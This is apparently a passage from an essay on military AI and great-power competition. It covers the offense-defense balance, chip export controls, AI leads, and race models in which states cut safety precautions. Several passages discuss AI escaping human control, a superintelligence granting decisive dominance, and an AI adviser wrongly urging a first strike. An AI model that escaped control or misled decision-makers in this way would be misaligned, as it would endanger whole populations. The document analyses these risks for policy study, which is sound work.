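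Attackers do better far behind the front. CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks* describes how Ukraine strikes Russian refineries and Russia strikes Ukrainian cities and infrastructure, both to get round the stalemate on the ground. Ukraine often stops more than 85 per cent of long-range attack drones, but in 2026 it had stopped only 10.2 per cent of ballistic missiles. Ballistic missiles are an old technology, so their low interception rate is not evidence about AI. When Jervis wrote about an advantage for the attacker, he had in mind occupying territory, which neither missiles nor drones can do. If new weapons make conquest harder and bombardment easier, whether attack has the advantage depends on what the attacker wants.

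Davis thinks the debate about attack and defence misses the point. Armies have to concentrate their troops both to take ground and to hold it, and drones kill concentrated troops. Armies therefore have to spread out, gather quickly to fight, and spread out again. This is a useful description of the tactics, but it seems compatible with an advantage for the defender, because an attacker has to move and gather in the open more often.

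The war in Ukraine is also better evidence about drones than about AI. Human operators still control most of the drones. Davis reports that AI helps some operators spot and track vehicles or steer the final approach, and that most of the computing happens on the ground. Swarms that coordinate their own attacks could have quite different effects.

### How the balance shifts as both sides build more

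AI may change the balance between offense and defense simply by giving both sides more of what they already have. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask what happens when an attacker and a defender both invest more.

The first model is of an invasion. In the main example, the front has ten points where the attacker might break through, and only a limited number of troops can usefully fit at each. The attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker fills as many points as it can to their limit.

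The second model is about zero days. A system has ten flaws, and each unit of effort finds one at random. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender has missed. If both sides make the same effort *x*, the attacker can expect *x*(10 − *x*)/10 usable flaws. The table gives the results of both models when the two sides invest equally.

| Units invested by each side | Attacking units that break through | Flaws only the attacker has found |
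|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

In both models, growth in both sides' resources first helps the attacker, because there are many gaps to exploit. Later it helps the defender, who eventually closes nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of the Maginot Line, which France did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. They find it plausible that the defence would have done notably better in 1940 if each side had twice the resources.

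Missile defence probably works differently, because every interceptor has some chance of missing. If both sides double their arsenals, the number of missiles that get through also doubles. Russia was on course to fire up to 840 ballistic missiles at Ukraine in 2026. CSIS calculates that 754 of them would get through if Ukraine kept stopping only 10.2 per cent.

Drone swarms could favor either attackers or defenders. Defending drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, so with enough of them a defender might close off the air around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this idea plausible but far from certain. If it is correct, larger swarms would help attackers for some time before they helped defenders, and nobody knows how long.

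The result for cyberattacks depends on defenders investing. As *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out, an attacker who invests will beat a defender who does not. Leading technology companies will probably invest, but many other organisations may lag behind. By contrast, *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) describes a model in which part of the attacker's AI works by eroding the defender's AI. The more the defender invests, the more each extra unit of attack is worth, so an early defensive advantage can shrink.

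The models rest on different assumptions, and none of them shows conclusively where cyber tools belong in Jervis's scheme. Garfinkel and Dafoe also say that defenders would benefit if both sides used similar automated tools, because both would tend to find the same flaws, leaving the attacker with fewer that only it knew about.

### Competition in speed

AI could make states less secure even if it favoured neither attack nor defence. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors fielded "Terminators" that made decisions, even bad ones, faster than people assisted by machines.

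Scharre calls this a classic security dilemma. He thinks people and machines together make the best decisions, but machines alone are faster. If one side removes people from some decisions, its forces can act sooner, so the other side has less time to respond and removes people too. Eventually both may have the same relative strength as before, but less control over what their forces do. Ships, bases and vehicles already have automatic defences against rockets and missiles because a human would be too slow. Scharre worries that militaries will apply the same reasoning to much larger decisions.

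He compares this with high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within milliseconds. Automated trading has contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices suddenly plunge or jump. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too fast. States have no regulator, so they would have to agree on circuit breakers themselves. The comparison may be too optimistic, because trading programs interact every day and their owners can learn from small failures, while the automated forces of two great powers might meet for the first time in a crisis.

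A fast first strike is most dangerous when an attacker needs only a modest advantage to conquer. Van Evera imagines a surprise attack that turns a state's 2-to-1 disadvantage into a 2-to-1 advantage. That shift could decide the war if attackers need a 1.5-to-1 advantage to conquer, but it achieves little if they need 3 to 1.

There is little direct evidence yet that machine speed causes escalation. In *Ukraine's Drone War*, Kasapoglu sees the war in Ukraine as an early form of "hyperwar", which combines AI, autonomous systems, sensors and software. A soldier in the open there may have only moments to hide, but the war as a whole has been slow. The Cold War offers indirect evidence. Kempkey and colleagues note that none of its proxy wars became a war between the superpowers, and they attribute this partly to leaders having hours to make decisions.

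Time also matters for the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen. A person can be formally in control of a decision, as the army targeter who kept clicking "accept" was, and still have only a few seconds to approve what a machine recommends.

### Whether uncertainty has to lead to arming

A state that cannot judge its rival's AI has reasons to wait before arming, because the rival's AI may be worse than feared and the best use for the technology may not be known yet. Whether waiting is sensible depends largely on how easily a late starter could catch up.

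Suppose that an AI programme costs 1 unit and fully protects a state that starts it now, while a state that waits loses 20 units if its rival has a dangerous capability. Starting now is worthwhile if the chance of this is above 5 per cent. If the state could start late and limit its loss to 3 units, the chance would have to be above 33 per cent. A government that sees the same 15 per cent chance in both cases should therefore start now in the first and wait in the second.

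Ukraine's experience shows that catching up is sometimes possible. The country had no real drone industry when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy says it will make 10 million drones in 2026, according to NPR. But Ukraine had foreign help and survived the first months of the invasion. Another country might not get that help or last that long. Jervis argued that when attackers can win quickly, a state cannot safely wait for clear evidence of a rival's build-up, because the war would be over before its own factories could deliver.

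Davis emphasises that no military advantage lasts, since the other side always adapts, and concludes that armies have to keep adapting just to stay level. But the same point can also count against buying early, because the equipment may soon be obsolete. Perhaps the best compromise is to do research now and delay large purchases until the technology is better understood. That would protect a state against surprise at a moderate cost, although its rival might not be able to tell whether it was only doing research or already buying on a large scale.

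The political scientist James Fearon argues that an advantage for the attacker should make states more cautious about war, because losing could mean total defeat. Van Evera accepts the logic but finds very few leaders in history who reasoned this way. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which states are worst off when attackers have a moderate advantage, because states must then spend heavily to deter each other and the wars that do occur are large. When attackers have a big advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper. In this model, even a modest shift towards attack could do a lot of harm if defence had been strong before.

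### Whether anyone can measure the balance

All of this assumes that an offence-defence balance exists. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines it as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the defender's forces. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the ratio is 3 to 1. Glaser and Kaufmann think critics have exaggerated how hard this is to measure. But if Garfinkel and Dafoe are right, the ratio at one level of spending may be a poor guide to the ratio at another.

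Blagden (2021) reviews the dispute in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*. Some critics think the cost ratio cannot be measured and prefer to count things like an attacker's casualties per unit of territory gained. Those who accept the idea of a balance disagree about whether it should include only technology or also geography, military doctrine and alliances.

The political scientist Keir Lieber rejects the usual rule that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders. Defenders also need mobility to reinforce threatened points and counterattack, and attackers also need firepower to break through. A fortress can help an attacker by freeing troops to fight elsewhere. Lieber also argues that Prussia in its wars of unification, and Germany in 1914 and 1939, went to war to improve their position and used whatever technology they had. Drones fit his argument because the same machine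 can stop an assault or support one.

Blagden agrees with Lieber that weapons are a poor guide to intentions, because an aggressor can buy forces that look defensive and use them differently later. But he thinks it would be absurd to deny that the ease of attack affects decisions about war. The German army seized France in 1940 but could not do the same to Britain across the English Channel, so the ease of attack depends on geography as well as technology. He argues that rivalry has political causes, and that the balance between offense and defense affects whether rivals think they could gain by fighting. If he is right, the balance does more to explain when competition over AI might lead to war than why states compete. It could still affect how much they spend, as Jervis argued.

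*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings of "offense-defense balance", including the incentive to attack, the cost and the extent of the damage, and concludes that asking whether offense or defense has the advantage is "probably not so useful". Narrower questions are more promising. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda look only at what drones could do for Taiwan. They find that drones could raise an invader's losses and complicate its supply lines, but only if Taiwan can buy them at a reasonable price, keep producing them and adapt its doctrine.

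Governments will act on their beliefs about the balance between offense and defense even if no one can measure it. Van Evera concludes from case studies of Europe, ancient China and the United States that these beliefs affect the risk of war more than the real balance does. He also finds that leaders perceive an advantage for the attacker more often than one exists. A government that cannot inspect its rival's AI, and has never fought against it, has little evidence to correct that mistake.

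## Why a rival's gain can count as a loss

The security dilemma explains why states fear each other's weapons. Mearsheimer's offensive realism also explains why a state might object to a rival's progress before that progress has produced any weapons. He treats power as relative, so a state can grow stronger every year and still become less safe if its rival grows faster. A government that thinks this way cares more about how far its military AI is ahead of a rival's than about how useful it is.

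### From uncertainty to relative power

Mearsheimer (2025) worries mainly about what a rival might want later. In 1945 the United States was fighting alongside China against Japan and alongside the Soviet Union against Germany. Within a few years, China and the Soviet Union were its adversaries and West Germany was becoming a close ally.

A rival's gain can matter even when war is unlikely. Mearsheimer thinks great-power war is improbable, especially between states whose nuclear forces could survive a first strike. But he argues that people worry constantly about even a small chance of something terrible, and that leaders worry most because they are responsible for a whole country.

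A state cannot control its rival's future intentions, but it can try to keep the rival too weak to act on bad ones. This is why states in Mearsheimer's theory always want more relative power. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he compared this to wanting to be the "biggest and baddest dude on the block", which he called the best way to survive even for someone who doesn't want to beat up the other kids. In *Reckless States and Realism*, Mearsheimer describes the states in Waltz's theory as wanting to be only somewhat more powerful than their potential rivals.

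In his 2026 article, Mearsheimer applies the argument to the period since 1800. He counts nine great-power wars before 1945 and finds that competition for security continued even as the set of great powers changed, according to India's World. He presents American engagement with China after the Cold War as a warning. Trade helped China grow rich, and China used its wealth to build military power, becoming a great power by about 2017.

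In a 2012 survey that Mearsheimer cites, 85 per cent of leading economists agreed that trade with China makes most Americans better off, and none disagreed. Mearsheimer can accept this because the question was about American living standards, not the balance of power. He thinks survival almost always comes before prosperity when the two conflict.

Maurizio Tinnirello applied offensive realism to AI in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*. Mearsheimer himself doubts that any state can dominate the whole world, largely because armies struggle to cross oceans. AI might remove that limit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites Tinnirello for the idea that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could replace anarchy with hierarchy.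 If this is possible, the winner would no longer need to fear anyone and the losers could no longer protect themselves, so offensive realists should expect unusually fierce competition. But this argument applies to superintelligence and is no reason to expect equally fierce competition over software like Maven.

### How much a rival's gain should weigh

In the late 1980s, the political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed the concern for relative gains as a formula. A simplified version is:

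*U* = own gain − *k* × rival's gain

Here *U* is the value of a deal to a state, and *k* is how much each unit of the rival's gain lowers that value. If *k* is 0, the state cares only about its own gain. If *k* is 1, a unit gained by the rival cancels out a unit gained by the state.

Suppose a deal gives state A 3 units and state B 5. If *k* is 0.5, the deal is worth 3 − (0.5 × 5) = 0.5 to A, so A accepts. If *k* is 0.8, it is worth 3 − (0.8 × 5) = −1, so A refuses, even though the deal would make it richer. A's decision changes at *k* = 0.6. Grieco's own version subtracts *k* times the gap between the two gains, which raises that threshold to 1.5, but A still refuses if *k* is high enough.

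A state that refuses a deal may object only to how the gains are split. The table shows what happens if the two states can divide the 8 units differently and both give the same weight to the other's gain.

| Weight on the rival's gain (*k*) | Value to A of getting 3 while B gets 5 | Shares for A that both states would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Anything from 0 to 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.7 to 5.3 |
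| 0.8 | −1 | 3.6 to 4.4 |
| 1 | −2 | Exactly 4, which is worth nothing to either |

As *k* rises, the states have to split the gains more evenly. This is manageable with money or fishing rights but much harder with AI. A state cannot easily hand over 45 per cent of a capability, and it may have little idea what its rival will do with a shared model or chip. At *k* = 0.5, A should accept its 3 units if B gets 5 and refuse if B gets 7, but it may be unable to tell which will happen.

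The size of *k*, which measures how much a state minds a rival gaining more than it does, depends on the circumstances. Robert Powell argued in 1991 that states mind a rival's gains when the rival could later use them in a war. When war would be too destructive to be a real option, states with the same goals can accept unequal gains. By this reasoning, nuclear weapons should keep *k* fairly low between the United States and China, unless AI gives one of them a way to win without heavy losses.

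Duncan Snidal showed in the same year that relative gains matter less when there are more states. Suppose A has four equally important rivals and compares itself with their average. B's 5 units then raise that average by only 1.25, so even at *k* = 0.8 the deal is worth 3 − 1 = 2 to A. A also risks falling behind if it refuses, because B can make a similar deal with another state. Snidal's argument probably applies only weakly to military AI, because the United States and China each regard the other as by far their most important competitor.

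The weight also depends on what the rival gains. Rendall and his co-authors point out that no state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. *k* is negative for knowledge of this kind, since each side is safer when the other has it.

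### Chip export controls as a test

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them. A chip sale brings revenue to an American company and computing power to China. A government that cared only about its country's income would allow the sale, so the controls look like a state giving up a gain to deny its rival a larger one.

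The United States has also exposed itself to retaliation. China controls 98 per cent of the world's supply of gallium, a metal used in some chips, and processes 90 per cent of rare earths, according to CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*. China imposed export controls on critical minerals during a trade dispute but later backed down.

The newest American rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. Chinese laboratories had been renting time on such chips abroad without importing them. The United States tightened its controls while the two presidents were trying to improve relations, as a realist would expect if the controls are about power.

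But Washington has also loosened its chip export controls. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, with the US government taking a quarter of the proceeds. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. In the formula, the payment raises America's gain without reducing China's, so a government with a high *k* would find it a poor reason to sell.

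Supporters of the sales also argued from relative gains. They claimed that access to American chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on them and slow the growth of China's own chip industry. If relative gains can justify both selling and refusing to sell, the policy is a weak test of the theory.

Other motives could explain the controls. The US government may want to keep chips away from the Chinese army and security services, gain leverage in trade talks or protect American AI companies from competition. Even a state with no interest in maximising its power has good reason to deny useful equipment to a potential enemy's army. The controls are good evidence that the United States will accept some losses to slow China down, but the H200 decision suggests that the losses it will accept are limited.

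### How long a lead lasts

Slowing a rival is worth more if a lead in AI lasts and the leader can turn it into power. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap of between four and 14 months. At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models were still some months behind. These comparisons leave out models that the laboratories have not released, and they do not measure how well either army uses AI.

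A single measure of who is ahead may also be misleading. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl criticises the Trump administration for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner. He argues that the United States and China are on different paths to AI leadership, so each could be ahead in something different.

Horowitz (2018) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that how long a military lead lasts depends partly on whether the technology has commercial uses. Technologies that do tend to spread quickly, because companies everywhere have reasons to copy and sell them. Many countries could therefore keep up if armies mostly adapt commercial AI, much as several competed in steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century. But if the most important military systems have no civilian equivalent,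 the country that builds them first could keep its advantage for longer. Horowitz gives the example of software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed.

He thought it was too early to say which would happen. Since then, the Pentagon has put a commercial language model into Maven and ordered that new models enter service within 30 days of release, which points towards rapid spread. But Horowitz also warned that the cost of computing power could favour the richest countries. Others can copy a finished model because it is software, but training one takes a lot of expensive hardware that is hard to copy. The United States tries to exploit this by using chip controls to make that hardware even harder to get.

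Having a technology first helps a military little if it doesn't know how to use it. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but was so attached to battleships that it used the planes mainly to spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and realised that a carrier could be a floating airfield. Horowitz thinks the leading power is the most likely to make this kind of mistake, because it sees the least reason to change.

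Fast adoption can outweigh a lead in development. Suppose one country develops a useful capability seven months before its rival, but its armed forces take 24 months to put it into service while the rival's take 12. The rival will be using it five months earlier.

Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a general-purpose technology such as electricity changes the balance of power slowly, as thousands of ordinary firms learn to use it. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and new manufacturing methods more widely and became the stronger economy. A century later, Japan succeeded in consumer electronics but did not overtake the United States, which made better use of computers across its economy. Ding therefore pays more attention to the supply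 of ordinary engineers than to who makes breakthroughs, and has argued that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at producing them.

*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) also views AI as changing the sources of national power and criticises treating it as one more capability. If this is right, a government that tracks only the gap between the best models is measuring the wrong thing. But Ding's cases unfolded over decades, and a war over Taiwan could come much sooner, so the cases are better evidence about which country will be stronger in 2050 than about who would win a war in 2030.

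A short-lived lead does not necessarily mean less competition. Horowitz expects a security dilemma whether AI spreads slowly or quickly. If it spreads slowly, states will fear that a rival could get ahead and stay there. If it spreads quickly, they will feel they have to move fast just to keep up.

### Whether superintelligence would be decisive

Ding's and Horowitz's arguments could both fail if AI began to improve itself. Rendall and his co-authors describe a process in which AI systems would help build better AI systems, which would be better still at building their successors, and progress could accelerate into what they call an intelligence explosion. A lead of a few months might then become enormous before the rival could catch up. They cite an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely if companies keep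 scaling up AI and nobody agrees to slow down.

Rendall and his co-authors cite this possibility as a reason not to race. In their view, the United States could lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of the AI. They also doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, at least judging by what it says and does in public. They worry that Americans who talk as if China were racing may persuade it to start.

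Horowitz thought it unlikely that one country would gain a large enough lead to secure its position before others caught up. Espionage is one reason to doubt such a lead, since a rival could steal the model instead of developing its own.

James Fearon makes a different objection in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that even a large lead in AI would not undo the effects of nuclear weapons. Before 1945, a state had to defeat its enemy's army to be able to destroy the enemy's cities, but a nuclear state can destroy them even while it is losing on the battlefield. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, and it would be just as dangerous if AI made the American economy ten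 times larger.

To escape this, Fearon says, a state would need either a near-perfect defence against nuclear attack or a first strike that destroyed nearly all of its enemy's weapons. He considers both very unlikely. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombers at the same time, using thousands of pieces of equipment that nobody could test together in realistic conditions. The target could add decoys or move its launchers at random. A missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port.

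Destroying all of a rival's launchers in a first strike would be difficult even with very reliable weapons. For example, if an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and each attempt is independent, its chance of destroying all of them is only about 37 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent per launcher, there is about a one in ten chance that at least one survives. The attacker would also have to trust an estimate of its own accuracy that it had never been able to check.

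Rendall and his co-authors reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They suggest that people trying to work out what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal may be like gorillas trying to work out how humans could defeat them. This is a good reason to avoid certainty, but unlike Fearon's list of obstacles, it is too general for a government to act on. Fearon's case is strong for any AI that resembles today's, but it weakens as AI moves further beyond human abilities.

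In Fearon's account, states also still have a good deal to compete over. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win even if the other has the better army. But a lead in AI could still decide a fight over territory that matters less to the defender. He mentions that China might use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, though he thinks the United States could make those forces much harder to hit.

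Nuclear weapons also do not fully protect survival as Mearsheimer defines it, which includes a state's control over its own political institutions. Fearon expects advanced AI to make propaganda and subversion worse, and a nuclear arsenal is little help against either. A nuclear-armed government could therefore feel safe from invasion and still fear its rival's AI.

False beliefs might be enough to cause a war. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do, whether or not they are right. A state that wrongly thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might attack first. Rendall and his co-authors suspect that for now most policymakers would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes such an attack less likely.

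### Whether nuclear-armed states can afford to fall behind

If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state can let a rival get ahead in AI without risking conquest. In *AI and Grand Strategy*, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use defensive realism to reach this conclusion for the United States. They argue that oceans and nuclear weapons already protect the country, so a gap between it and China matters only if it is large enough to threaten American security. They do not consider China's pursuit of AI dominance an existential threat, and they would rely less on trade restrictions and more on economic partnerships that give the United States access to chips and minerals.

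Lonergan and Jensen in effect recommend a low *k* in the formula. Mearsheimer could object that the United States is unusually lucky in its geography, and that today's gap is a poor guide to the gap in twenty years. The objection is weaker for a country with a secure nuclear arsenal than for one without. A much smaller Chinese lead could be dangerous for Taiwan, or for American forces stationed near it.

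Even Lonergan and Jensen think the United States should strive to lead the world in AI, and they favour lighter regulation, cheaper energy and more data centres, including some on army bases. They also expect drones to replace some soldiers, which could reduce the defence budget. If the United States followed their advice, it would fight fewer wars and make fewer threats, but China would still see it building more computing power and more drones.

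## How fear of falling behind leads states to accept more risk

A nuclear-armed state might be safe even if a rival got ahead in AI, but its government may be unwilling to take that chance. A government that fears falling behind can spend more, and it can also save time by testing less. Several economists and political scientists have modelled this choice. In most of their models, a state can rationally use a system it considers unsafe, either because it thinks losing to its rival would be almost as bad as a disaster or because it expects the rival to take the same risk.

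### Why a leader may cut its precautions

Much of this work builds on a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman presented in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They designed it for teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, but it works equally well for two states.

Each state has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a state down, so its score is its capability level minus its safety level. The state with the higher score builds the system first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its system has an 80 per cent chance of working and a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster that ruins both states.

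A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) that an enmity of 0.4 means a rival's win is 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 1, a rival's win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the states know each other's capabilities, that the leader is ahead by *d*, and that it chooses safety *s*. The laggard has two options:

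- It can let the leader win. The leader's system works with probability *s*, so the laggard can expect (1 − *e*)*s*.
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It then wins, and can expect about *s* − *d*.

Overtaking is better if *s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore set its safety level no higher than *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, or a more reckless rival will overtake it.

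With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader raises its safety level to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40 per cent.

| Leader's advantage (*d*) | Disaster risk at enmity 1 | At enmity 0.5 | At enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
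| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

If neither state is ahead, disaster is certain at any enmity above zero. Both would do better if they took every precaution, since each would then have an even chance of winning safely. But unlike in the stag hunt, trust would not be enough to keep them doing so, because a state that was sure its rival would take every precaution could still gain by taking slightly fewer.

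Armstrong and his co-authors also found that information can make a race more dangerous. If enmity is 1 and each of two states' capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, their formulas give a 50 per cent risk of disaster when neither state knows even its own capability, and 67 per cent when both know their own and each other's. The risk is higher with more information because states that discover they are nearly level have the most to gain from a small shortcut. More competitors usually raise the risk too. When no state knows any capability, having five states instead of two raises it from 50 to 80 per cent.

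The assumption that a disaster ruins both sides fits an AI that escapes human control better than it fits software like Maven. If Maven mislabels a building, for example, China loses nothing. A state that is behind has less reason to overtake a hasty leader if it expects the haste to hurt only the leader, because it can wait for the leader to fail.

Accidents with ordinary military AI can also harm people in other countries. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) points out that criminals have stolen and used cyberweapons developed by the US government, endangering people in many countries. It also describes a hypothetical AI adviser that wrongly concludes an attack is imminent and recommends striking first.

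### Luck, time and desperate laggards

In the original model, the state with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, which matters less as a number called decisiveness rises. If one state's score is 0.2 higher than the other's, it has a 55 per cent chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1 and a 98 per cent chance at 20. Cutting safety by 0.2 therefore achieves little when the race depends mostly on luck, but nearly decides the race when luck plays only a small part. As luck disappears, the results approach those of Armstrong and his co-authors.

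Emery-Xu and his co-authors find that open knowledge of both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when luck matters little. States compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but they cut their precautions drastically when they learn that they are close.

The model's example of decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it could have a bomb. Its spending on the project then rose, reaching 0.4 per cent of GDP by 1944. In 1945 it went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations had shown this to be improbable,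 but some of the scientists remained worried until the test was over. The example fits the model, but the United States was also at war by 1942, which was reason enough to hurry.

For most military AI, a small lead is probably not decisive. If Horowitz and Ding are right that using a technology well matters more than inventing it, a state gains little by skipping tests to finish development a few months earlier. Superintelligence could be different, if a small lead would quickly become a large one.

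Stafford and his co-authors add time to their model, so states learn as they go and can wait to deploy a technology until they understand it better. They compare the result to a running race. Runners who are far behind give up, and runners who are neck and neck may not risk being caught cheating. The runner most tempted to cheat is a little way behind and can still win, but only by cheating. A hostile and fairly capable laggard is therefore dangerous, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. When hostility is only moderate, or the laggard is very weak, the laggard holds back, and a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one.

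This complicates any policy of staying well ahead, because a long lead may discourage a rival but a medium one may make it reckless. The model cannot be used to determine in advance how long the lead must be.

Stafford and his co-authors also find that safety research can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose a state can deploy a modest weapon with a 5 per cent risk of disaster or a powerful one with a 30 per cent risk, and chooses the modest one. If researchers reduce the powerful weapon's risk to 12 per cent, the state may switch to it, which raises the risk it runs from 5 to 12 per cent. Further research makes everyone safer only when it brings the powerful weapon's risk below 5 per cent.

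### Whether a worse disaster makes states more careful

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that states already in a race would not slow down, however severe the possible disaster. If a disaster would hurt a state equally whether it or its rival caused it, the size of the disaster does not affect the state's decision.

In a simple example, two states are racing to deploy a military AI system. The first to deploy gains 10 if there is no disaster, and the other gains nothing. The chance of disaster is 20 per cent whoever deploys first, and each state would lose 100 in one. A state that deploys first can expect (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 100) = −12. If it waits and its rival deploys, it can expect −20. It therefore deploys, even though it expects a loss. If each state would lose 1,000 in a disaster, the figures become −192 and −200, and deploying is still better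 by 8.

The argument depends on the premise that waiting does not reduce the chance of disaster. If waiting cut that chance to 10 per cent, perhaps because the rival would feel less hurried, the state could expect −10 from waiting and −12 from deploying, so it should wait. The worse the disaster, the stronger the reason to wait. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. He says their model describes states deciding whether to start a race, while his describes states already in one.

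Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for both possibilities. In their model, two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. The result depends on the gap between their capabilities, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control and how uncertain the technology is. There are four possible "worlds":

| World | What the states do | When it arises |
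|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause. | Losing control would be so costly that racing is not worthwhile for either. |
| Preemption | Both race. | Each fears the rival's first-mover advantage more than a catastrophe, especially when they are nearly level. |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other. | Both prefer a mutual pause but fear pausing alone. |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races. | The leader fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard sees a small chance to overtake. |

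Roussel and his co-authors assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. In a simplified case using this figure, the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and a state that races always beats one that pauses. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*.

If its rival pauses, a state can expect 0.5 from pausing too and 0.85 − 0.15*C* from racing, where *C* is the harm from a catastrophe. Racing is then better only if *C* is below about 2.3. If its rival races, the state can expect −0.15*C* from pausing and 0.425 − 0.15*C* from racing. The expected harm from catastrophe is the same for both choices, so racing is better whatever the value of *C*.

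Tan's argument therefore holds in this case when the rival is already racing, but not when it might pause. Once a catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a safe win is good, the states move from Preemption to Trust. A mutual pause is then possible, but fear of disaster isn't enough to bring it about. In the full model, a state that pauses sometimes wins anyway, so if a catastrophe would be bad enough, pausing can be worthwhile even against a rival that races.

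All of this depends on what governments believe, and few have published an estimate of the risk. Roussel and his co-authors think concern about losing control is growing, which would make a pause more likely. Rendall and colleagues are less hopeful, and suggest that officials in a race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race in which each side can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger grows as the leading side gets further ahead of that research. Both sides race when the danger is low and keep pace with safety research when it is high. In between, either outcome is possible, so two pairs of rivals facing the same danger could behave differently. The players in the model are companies, but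 Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also model companies in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. They find that once the market is large enough, firms race towards general AI even though they expect reaching it to leave them worse off.

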